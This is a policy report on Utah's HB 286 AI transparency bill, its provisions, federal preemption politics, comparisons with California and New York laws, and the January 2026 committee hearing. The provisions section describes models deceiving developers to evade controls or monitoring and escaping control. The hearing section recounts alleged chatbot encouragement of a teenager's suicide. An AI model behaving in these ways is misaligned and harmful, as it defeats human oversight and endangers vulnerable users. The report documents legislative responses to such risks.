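# How Utah's AI transparency bill, HB 286, stalled in the 2026 legislative session

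## AI rules in Utah and Washington before the 2026 session

Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in the Utah House in January 2026. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote on 27 January, but the full House set it aside on 5 February. A White House office opposed the bill in a one-sentence memo dated 12 February. The bill died when the session ended on 6 March, without a House vote on passage.

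The bill drew attention well outside Utah because it divided Republicans. President Donald Trump's administration wanted a single, light set of national AI rules instead of fifty sets of state rules. Utah's Republican-led legislature had spent two years writing its own, and in 2025 dozens of its members publicly opposed a federal attempt to stop states from doing so.

### Utah's AI laws of 2024 and 2025

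In 2024, Utah became the first state with a law aimed specifically at generative AI, which produces text, sound or images in reply to a user, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), or SB 149, dealt mainly with disclosure. If a customer asked, a business using a chatbot in dealings under the state's consumer-protection laws had to disclose that the customer was talking to a machine. People in licensed occupations had to disclose this at the start, whether or not anyone asked. A business could not defend itself against a consumer-protection charge by arguing that the AI had made the false statement. Fines were up to $2,500 per violation.

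SB 149 also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a small unit of the state's Department of Commerce. The office studies AI and recommends legislation. More unusually, it can relax existing rules for a single product while the state watches how the product performs. The statute calls such a deal a "regulatory mitigation agreement"; most people call the programme a sandbox. A company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and a plan for monitoring the risks, and it must report any harm to consumers immediately. An agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended once for up to another 12. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it can grant relief only in partnership with the agency that regulates the industry in question.

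By January 2026, Utah had made at least three of these agreements. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists one with ElizaChat for a mental-health app that schools can offer teenagers, one with Dentacor for help diagnosing dental conditions, and one with Doctronic for renewing prescriptions. State officials announced the Doctronic pilot two weeks before the 2026 session opened. The company said its system agreed with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported.

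In 2025 legislators narrowed the disclosure rules. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), or SB 226, a business has to disclose its use of AI only in response to a "clear and unambiguous request". Licensed professionals have to disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health or financial data or gives advice that people may rely on for significant decisions. The bill also postponed the expiry of the 2024 act from May 2025 to July 2027. Sen. Kirk Cullimore, a Republican who was Senate majority leader by the 2026 session, sponsored both SB 149 and SB 226.

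A separate law that year, HB 452, covered chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require such a chatbot to identify itself as AI before first use, after a seven-day gap in use, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or conversations, or use what people type to choose which advertisements they see. *Chatbots in Check*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the law partly to the state's sandbox agreement for testing a student mental-health chatbot.

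HB 452 also contains the closest precedent in Utah law for HB 286's safety plans. A supplier can file a policy with the state describing how it tests its chatbot before release, what harms it foresees and how it responds to them. If it also keeps the required records and follows the policy, it gains a defence against certain charges under the state's licensing law. Filing is voluntary, whereas HB 286 would have made the plans compulsory. Enforcement under the 2025 laws was also mild. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) lists the Division of Consumer Protection as the enforcer of both laws, with administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

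Before he became a legislator, Fiefia led technology sales teams at companies including Workday and Google, according to Future Caucus' *Representative Doug Fiefia (R-UT)*. He won his House seat in November 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Doug Fiefia*, and passed the Digital Choice Act in his first session. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025), as the act is formally titled, lets people in Utah move their social media data to a competing service. That data includes the "social graph", the record of a person's connections, posts and reactions. The act also requires social media companies to build interfaces on open technical standards so that services can exchange data when a user consents. Most of it took effect on 1 July 2026.

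By the summer of 2025, Future Caucus, an organisation for young legislators, had made Fiefia co-chair of a national task force on state AI policy alongside Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat (Deseret News, *Utah lawmaker to lead national task force on AI policy*, 2025).

### The moratorium fight of June 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's budget and tax package, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can do this when it acts within its powers because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme.

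Senators then replaced the outright ban with a financial condition. According to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*, the new version made $500 million in AI infrastructure grants conditional on states pausing enforcement of their AI laws. By late June the condition applied to federal broadband money, and it was likely to have much the same effect as a ban, according to KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the provision as "a single national standard" that American companies needed to stay ahead of China, but it would have halted state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

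Fiefia wrote a letter asking Utah's congressional delegation to remove the provision. Utah House leaders and 62 state legislators sent the letter, KSL reported. The signers came from both parties and included House Speaker Mike Schultz, a Republican, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. They wrote that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and freeze progress in states that were working with industry to get the rules right. Utah Attorney General Derek Brown had joined attorneys general from other states in a similar protest in May.

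The signers had different objections. Fiefia defended states' rights, telling reporters "We will not give over our control" merely because the federal government thought it necessary for winning a race. Gov. Spencer Cox, also a Republican, agreed with the administration that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would slow the country down, but wanted an exception for what he called smart regulation. He thought Utah's approach qualified because it did not tell companies how to develop their models. Cullimore signed the letter, but he thought the moratorium's real target was "foundational regulations", meaning rules that restrict the technology companies can build. He said federal conditions aimed only at those rules would be "appropriate", but complained that the drafting was so broad that it also covered Utah's consumer laws.

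Fiefia and Cullimore could sign the same document while Congress was considering a blanket ban. They would disagree over a state bill on the developers of large models, and Cullimore had described his likely objection to such a bill seven months before Fiefia introduced one.

After a procedural challenge, the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision could stay in the budget bill. But on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it, and the bill became law without it.

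### The executive order of December 2025

Congress had not passed a statute, so on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, and the law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that this order did not overturn any existing or proposed state AI law. It directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states by other means.

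The first was litigation. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second category is relevant to any transparency bill because a duty to publish safety plans is compelled disclosure, but the order covers such a duty only if it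 may be unconstitutional. A related section asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order also put financial pressure on states. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to certain leftover funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, a federal scheme for extending high-speed internet. Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could reserve them for states that either did not enact a conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce one. This grant provision had the most direct bearing on bills still in a legislature, because the Commerce list covered only existing laws and its deadline of 11 March 2026 fell five days after Utah's session ended.

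The order contains an exception for child safety, whose scope matters because Fiefia presented HB 286 largely as a child-safety measure. In section 8, Trump asked two White House advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law preempting state AI laws, but told them that it "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on several subjects, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

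The restriction therefore applies to what the two advisers may recommend to Congress. The sections on the task force, the Commerce list and the grants contain no similar restriction, so the Justice Department could sue over a state child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could list one as onerous, without violating the order. Congress could also ignore the recommendation and preempt any state laws it chose. The opening section calls for a national framework that protects children, but this too concerns a future federal law.

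Commentary on the order was often unclear about whether it exempted state child-safety laws. *White House AI Policy Update*, from the law firm Mintz, opened by saying the order "hinted at an exemption from federal preemption" for such laws. Further down, it more accurately said that the order holds no categorical exemption for state laws with a child-safety rationale and that the administration seemed to keep its discretion to challenge them.

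At first, the order did not look like much of a threat to Utah. State Senate leaders said in January 2026 that the White House had "backed away" from litigating Utah's approach, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children*. They were referring to the approach Utah had followed until then, which Cullimore called a "super light touch" on the development of AI.

### How a bill moves through the Utah Legislature

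Utah's legislature meets for about 45 days a year, and its 2026 session ran from 20 January to 6 March. A new House bill goes first to the House Rules Committee, whose members the speaker appoints. That committee normally sends the bill to a standing committee, where the public can testify and members can amend the bill or replace its full text with a substitute. If the standing committee recommends the bill, it returns to the House floor.

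A bill has three "readings" in the House. The first is its introduction, and the second is its placement on a calendar after committee. At the third, members debate the bill and take the final vote. The Utah Legislature's *Title HR4. House Floor Procedures* requires 38 votes for passage, a majority of the 75 seats.

Bills come up in calendar order, but a member can move to "circle" one, which keeps its place on the calendar but suspends action on it. *How a Bill Becomes a Law in Utah* (2017), a plain-language guide, describes circling as a pause until changes or agreements allow the sponsor to bring the bill back, and sponsors do use it that way. The formal rules make circling more powerful than the guide suggests. A simple majority of the members present can circle a bill, and debate on the bill itself must stop once someone makes the motion. Only the sponsor can move to uncircle a House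 bill, and that motion also needs a majority. A majority that prefers not to vote on a bill can therefore leave it circled indefinitely, without any member having to go on record against it.

A House member's bill then becomes harder to pass as the session nears its end. After the 42nd day, the House may not take up its own members' bills, apart from appropriations, unless 50 members vote to suspend the rule. The House Rules Committee also gains influence late in the session, during a stage called sifting. It can receive bills back from the third reading calendar, and it recommends which of them should return to the floor and in what order, according to the Utah Legislature's *House Rules Committee* rules. It can also hold a bill. Members can vote to lift a bill out of the committee, but in the last three days this takes two-thirds of those present.

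A bill that passes the House must then go through the Senate and to the governor. The Senate ordinarily votes on each bill twice but often waives one of the votes late in the session.

Every Utah bill opens with an enacting clause, "Be it enacted by the Legislature of the state of Utah", and has no legal force without it. Members can deliberately kill a bill by striking the clause during debate, which takes 38 votes. Records also list the clause as struck for bills that ran out of time, so when a bill fails, this final entry usually sounds more dramatic than what happened. For example, Open States, a site that tracks legislation, shows that a 2025 House bill had its enacting clause struck at the end of the session, though it never got past its first reading and received no votes.

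## What HB 286 would have required

HB 286 relied on safety plans that the largest AI developers would have had to write, publish and follow. It set no technical standard for AI models and would not have required companies to get state approval before releasing them.

Fiefia's original text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is dated 19 January. He replaced it with the first substitute, dated 28 January, which the Legislature published under the same title. The substitute added an account to hold penalty money and pay for enforcement, named Sen. Michael McKell as the Senate sponsor and corrected two cross-references. It did not change any definition, duty or penalty.

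Fiefia had made larger concessions earlier. He told the committee that he had removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety protocol standards, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (2026). Neither appears in the original text, so he must have dropped them before introducing the bill.

### Who the bill covered

A developer's duties depended mainly on how much computing power it had used and how much money it made. The bill defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who had trained or begun training such a model was a frontier developer, except universities working exclusively on academic research.

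Most of the bill's duties would have applied only to large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, which reviews laws in other states with almost the same thresholds, estimates that only a few companies may currently meet them.

The bill dealt with two types of risk. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares did not count as property loss. The model also had to contribute in one of three ways:

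- by helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill excluded some risks even if the harm would be that large. A developer would not have had to plan for its model repeating information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form, or for lawful activity by the federal government. Nor would it have had to plan for harm from its model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

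A child safety risk concerned a single child and could arise only in a covered chatbot, meaning a conversational AI service that minors were likely to use and that had at least one million monthly users. The chatbot's behaviour counted if a person who behaved the same way towards a minor would be considered to have intentionally or recklessly caused death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Courts would therefore not have had to decide whether software can intend anything. The bill did not define severe emotional distress.

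The child-safety rules would also have covered more models. They would have applied to any general-purpose model that a large frontier developer used in its own covered chatbot, even if the model fell below 10^26 operations.

### Safety plans and public statements

Every large frontier developer would have had to publish a public safety plan on its website, describing in detail how it managed catastrophic risks. The plan would have had to explain how the company decided that a model's capabilities had become dangerous, what it did to reduce the danger, and how it reviewed that work before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. It would also have had to cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used in-house would get around the company's oversight.

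Many AI companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks (TechBuzz News, 2026), but Utah did not require them to disclose those frameworks. HB 286 would have required a company to publish a safety plan and to "implement" and "comply with" it. The company would still have chosen what to promise, and the Office of AI Policy would have had no power to reject a weak plan, so a company that set a low standard and met it would have complied. A company that made a material change to its plan would have had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

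A large frontier developer that ran a covered chatbot would also have needed a child protection plan describing how it assessed and reduced child safety risks, used outside evaluators, responded to incidents and made sure its staff followed the plan. The bill did not require any particular safeguard, such as age checks, parental controls or limits on what a chatbot could discuss.

HB 286 would have required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summaries would have included the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The same rule would have applied to child-safety assessments before a new or substantially modified model went into a covered chatbot. The full assessments could have stayed private.

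The ban on false statements was broader than the publication duties. It would have barred all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements or omissions about catastrophic or child safety risks, or about how they managed those risks. It would also have barred large developers from misleading the public about whether they were following their plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances would have been exempt.

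### Reports to the state

A large frontier developer would have had 15 days after discovering a safety incident to report it to the Office of AI Policy. The term covered child safety incidents and four types of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, or the weights are altered, stolen or accidentally released;
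- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this either injures or kills someone or shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

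If a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have had to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. This deadline would not have applied to child safety incidents. A company that found its chatbot encouraging one teenager to commit suicide would normally have had the full 15 days to report it, even if the teenager was still in danger.

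The bill's definition of a child safety *risk* expressly included self-harm, but its definition of a child safety *incident* did not mention it, which left unclear whether a company would have had to report a suicide.

Large developers would also have had to send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, at least every three months unless the office agreed to another schedule. These summaries would have given the state some information about models that the public could not yet use. The office could have shared incident reports and internal-use reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From November 2027, it would have given a legislative committee an annual report with anonymised totals and recommendations for changing the law.

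HB 286 would have allowed the office to let companies use an alternative way to comply if the federal government created equivalent or stricter incident-reporting requirements. The office could have done the same for federal guidance documents.

### Whistleblowers and confidentiality

The whistleblower rules would have protected employees of every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. An employee could report an act to the office in writing if they reasonably believed that it broke the bill's safety rules or posed a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety, or to a minor. The employer could not fire, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against the employee for the report, or for using the company's own internal reporting process. It also could not use a contract to stop employees from reporting such acts. The office would have had to keep the employee's identity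 confidential, except in criminal investigations.

Large developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, give an employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accused would not have received the report.

An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued, and a court could have ordered reinstatement, double back pay with interest, actual damages and payment of legal costs. The employee would have had to prove that the protected activity was the reason for the employer's action. An employee who knowingly or recklessly gave false information would have lost the protection, and a court could have made that employee pay the employer's legal fees.

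HB 286 would have let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies would have had to describe what kind of information they had removed and why, as far as they could without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Reports to the office could have been withheld from the public if they met conditions in Utah's public-records law.

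### Penalties

HB 286 would have let the attorney general sue large frontier developers that broke its safety and transparency rules. The maximum civil penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with no cap on the total.

The headline of PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* described a $1 million penalty cap, although the article gave both figures. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* gave only the $3 million figure and tied the fines to harm or to breaches of "ethical guardrails". The bill did not define any such guardrails, and a company could owe a penalty for filing a report late, even if it harmed no one. Deseret News had reported both figures correctly on 22 January.

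The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimates that the bill would bring in $1 million in annual revenue, assuming the state penalised one first-time violation a year. It puts the annual cost of administration and enforcement at $227,700.

The bill's penalties would have applied only to large developers, so it set no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that lied about its risks. The penalties also would not have covered the whistleblower rules, which employees would have had to enforce through their own lawsuits. The bill gave parents no new right to sue over a missing or broken child protection plan, but it left their existing legal rights intact.

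### How the rules would have applied to three invented companies

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a frontier model, had $600 million in revenue last year and runs a chatbot with 3 million monthly users, many of them teenagers. Alder is a large frontier developer with a covered chatbot, so all of the bill's duties apply to it. It then puts a new model into the chatbot without publishing a child-safety summary, reports a critical safety incident after 40 days and falsely announces that it is following its public safety plan. If a court treats these as three separate violations, Alder could owe up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two. The total of $7 million is about 1.2% of its annual revenue.

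Birch has also trained a frontier model, but its revenue is $200 million and it has no affiliates. It does not need to publish plans or summaries, or report incidents. It may not mislead the public about the risks it creates, retaliate against whistleblowers or use contracts to silence them. The attorney general cannot seek the bill's civil penalty if Birch breaks the ban on false statements, but a whistleblower can sue if Birch fires them. If a company with $400 million in revenue bought Birch, their combined revenue would make Birch a large frontier developer in the following year.

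Cedar runs a companion app, a chatbot that imitates a friend or romantic partner. The app has 5 million monthly users, mostly teenagers, and uses a model that Cedar licenses from Alder. Cedar has never trained a frontier model, so the bill would have placed no duties on it, however large its revenue or dangerous its app. Alder's child protection plan would not have had to cover the app either, because the bill defined child safety risks in terms of chatbots that the developer itself operates. Fiefia addressed companion chatbots in a separate bill, HB 438.

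The incident rules might still have applied indirectly to Cedar's app. The bill's definition of a child safety incident covered any chatbot with enough users, whoever operated it. Read literally, the bill would have required Alder to report an incident it discovered in Cedar's app.

### Comparison with California and New York

Two states had already passed similar laws. California Gov. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

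HB 286 followed the same approach as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check their claims.

The table below compares HB 286 with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate.

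| | HB 286 (Utah) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | At least 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | At least $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Catastrophic-risk plan | Yes | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
| Child protection plan | Yes, for covered chatbots | No | No |
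| Risk summaries | Before release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Basic model information from smaller frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who reports incidents | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
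| Reports on internal use | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees of frontier developers | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
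| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

The catastrophic-risk provisions in all three texts are nearly identical. Each requires a plan covering the same ten topics in the same order, often in the same words. Model Republic, a newsletter that supported the bill, described HB 286 as modelled on SB 53, which is accurate for these provisions.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the House committee that HB 286 went "well beyond" California and New York by adding requirements and accelerating timelines. TechNet was right about the requirements but mostly wrong about the timelines.

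The child protection plan was the largest addition. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a plan or makes companies report incidents involving a single child's conversations with a chatbot. New York has separate rules for chatbots, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so comparing HB 286 with the RAISE Act alone somewhat overstates the difference between Utah and New York.

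HB 286 was also broader than the California and New York laws in several less visible ways. Those laws require a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. HB 286 would have required a report even if nobody was hurt, and would have covered accidental releases. The other laws count help with weapons of mass destruction only if it is "expert-level", a qualification HB 286 did not include. HB 286's ban on misleading statements would have covered omissions, which the other laws do not mention.

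The whistleblower rules are harder to rank. HB 286 would have protected many more employees than California's SB 53 does and offered them double back pay, but SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. HB 286 would have left the burden of proof on the employee.

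HB 286 would have required less in other respects. California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models, such as their intended uses. HB 286 would not have applied either requirement to smaller developers. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, renew their filing every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. The state opened registration in the autumn of 2026, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

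HB 286's penalties would have matched New York's and exceeded California's. For three violations of duties common to all three texts, a large developer could face up to $7 million in penalties in Utah or New York, and up to $3 million in California.

New York's law was much stricter than HB 286 when TechNet testified on 27 January. As it then stood, it prohibited companies from deploying models that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. HB 286 had no such prohibition, and its maximum penalties were a tenth as high. TechNet may reasonably have been comparing the bill with New York's milder amendment, which the governor had already negotiated and lawmakers had introduced on 6 January.

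TechNet also called the bill "overly prescriptive", a weak description given that the bill let companies choose their own safety measures. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. States have since gone further than Utah's proposal. Illinois became the first to require third-party audits, according to KPMG, the kind of requirement Fiefia had removed. California enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

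HB 286 would have given companies 15 days to report incidents, the same as California, while New York gives them three. Its 24-hour limit for emergencies and 30-day limit for publishing changes to a plan matched those in both states. The only stricter deadline was for risk summaries, which HB 286 required before a release, while California and New York also accept them at the time of release. Companies would have had little time to prepare, because the bill was due to take effect on 6 May 2026, two months after the session ended. California gave companies three months from the governor's signature, and New York gave them more than a year.

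## January 2026: introduction and the committee vote

Fiefia published HB 286 on Monday 19 January 2026, the day before the session opened. Eight days later the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, of which he was a member, heard the bill and recommended it to the full House.

### Fiefia's case for the bill

Fiefia argued that competition had made safety an afterthought for AI companies, so the state needed a way to hold them to their own safety protocols. He told Deseret News that AI was "already shaping kids' lives and the rules just haven't caught up". He said he had met several parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots, and one whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot.

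Fiefia also presented the bill as compatible with Trump's agenda. "We want to work with the administration and not fight it," he said. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore was already warning that the bill could conflict with the intent of the December 2025 executive order. Courts had put Utah's social media protections for children on hold, and Fiefia hoped to keep HB 286 from being blocked too by working with "all of tech and AI companies" on a consensus. But the industry group TechNet testified against the bill five days after Deseret News published the interview.

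Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, campaigned for HB 286 from the start. Secure AI Project, based in San Francisco, helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News. Fiefia's press release, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quoted both groups. Adam Billen of Encode AI argued that social media had shown families could not rely on technology companies to protect them voluntarily.

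### The death of Adam Raine

At the committee hearing, Fiefia began with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Adam first asked the chatbot for help with homework and came to confide in it about depression and thoughts of self-harm. Fiefia said it discouraged him from letting anyone intervene and offered to help him write a suicide note. *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) reports Fiefia's account at length but gives the boy's surname as Reid.

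"This was preventable," Fiefia told the committee. He said OpenAI had rushed out the model Adam used in order to keep up with a competitor, and that "a teenager paid the price".

The exchanges he described match those in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the complaint that Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present its own new model. They say this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Fiefia told the committee that the competitor had "just released theirs". In the complaint, OpenAI released first, but the difference doesn't affect his point about competitive pressure.

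Fiefia, as Ginos quotes him, presented the family's claims as fact, but OpenAI disputes them. In a November 2025 court filing, the company denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to support resources more than 100 times. They also cited terms of use that prohibit asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI says a California court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

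Even if every allegation is true, HB 286 would have addressed only some of the failures. OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before putting a new model into ChatGPT, which might have let outsiders see that the testing was thin. The company would not have had to test for longer unless its own child protection plan promised more. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want OpenAI to adopt age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. HB 286 would not have required any of these measures.

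The case also shows a gap in the bill's reporting rules. The Raines say ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices after his death. HB 286 gave companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but did not specify whether an automated flag on a message would count as discovery. The bill did allow the Office of AI Policy to create a way for the public to report incidents, so parents in the Raines' position might have been able to alert the state themselves.

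Fiefia could therefore use the case to argue for more disclosure. It is much weaker evidence that his bill would have prevented Adam's death.

### The January poll

Fiefia announced the bill with a poll that seemed to show almost no opposition. Secure AI Project and Encode AI paid Public Opinion Strategies to survey Utah voters in January. According to Deseret News, more than 90% of voters supported every component of HB 286, and about 80% did so strongly. In the same poll, 78% wanted lawmakers to prioritise AI safety bills and 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws.

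The headline of Fiefia's press release claimed that "a staggering 90% of Utah voters support the bill". Further down, the release described a more general poll question: whether AI developers should have to adopt "safety and security protocols" against critical risks and harm to children. 90% of the voters polled were in favour and 76% were strongly in favour. A voter could agree with that and still oppose HB 286, for example because they preferred a federal law or disliked the penalties.

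Deseret News also left out some context when it reported that 71% of voters worried that the state would not regulate AI enough. In the press release, Utah Policy reported that 71% were *more* concerned about too little regulation, "potentially harming children and consumers". This wording suggests that voters had to choose between two worries, and that the pollsters linked one of them to harm to children.

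Neither the press release nor Deseret News gave the sample size, the margin of error or the full questions. Without the questions, readers cannot tell whether voters heard any argument against the bill before answering. The poll's sponsors also had an interest in the result, since one of them had helped shape the bill. The figures may still be accurate, but the 90% is best read as general support for protecting children from AI.

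Another survey found smaller majorities. In December 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, which also favours AI regulation, polled 6,200 American voters, including more than 500 in Utah. Its *Utah Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of Utah Republicans and 68% of Utah Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. When asked how AI would affect society, 70% of Utah voters called it either concerning or a big threat. These majorities are clear but well short of 90%, and the question on regulation was about who may regulate AI, not about a particular bill.

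A later poll by the Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank that advocates parent-centred policy, found that voters broadly supported AI regulation but gave parents, technology companies and schools more responsibility than government for keeping children safe. All three polls found support for some regulation of AI, but only the two groups campaigning for HB 286 produced a figure near 90%, and Fiefia's headline misapplied it to the whole bill.

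### The hearing on 27 January

The committee met from 2:19 to 3:30 p.m. and also dealt with two other bills, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). It therefore spent at most a little over an hour on HB 286.

Fiefia presented the bill with Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Deseret News (2026) reported that Gordon-Levitt was in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival and that the national groups working with Fiefia on the bill had put the two men in touch. Gordon-Levitt had been campaigning for AI regulation for months, had spoken at Utah's AI summit in December, and was preparing to direct a film about AI for Netflix.

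Gordon-Levitt spoke for about four minutes. He called himself a tech enthusiast and expected AI to help science and medicine, but said the companies building it followed only one principle, "making money". He argued that society works best when the public good balances market incentives, and that AI had no such balance "because there are virtually no laws governing it". This exaggerated the situation in Utah, which already regulated mental-health chatbots and required some businesses to disclose their use of AI. But the state had no law requiring the developers of the largest models to publish how they managed serious risks.

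Lawmakers left other committee meetings to have their pictures taken with Gordon-Levitt, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. KSL also wrote that his pitch "appeared to sway the committee", but the vote alone doesn't show how much difference he made.

Fiefia also warned of dangers beyond those to individual children, saying that when powerful AI systems fail or people misuse them, the damage "can spread fast and affect a lot of people at once".

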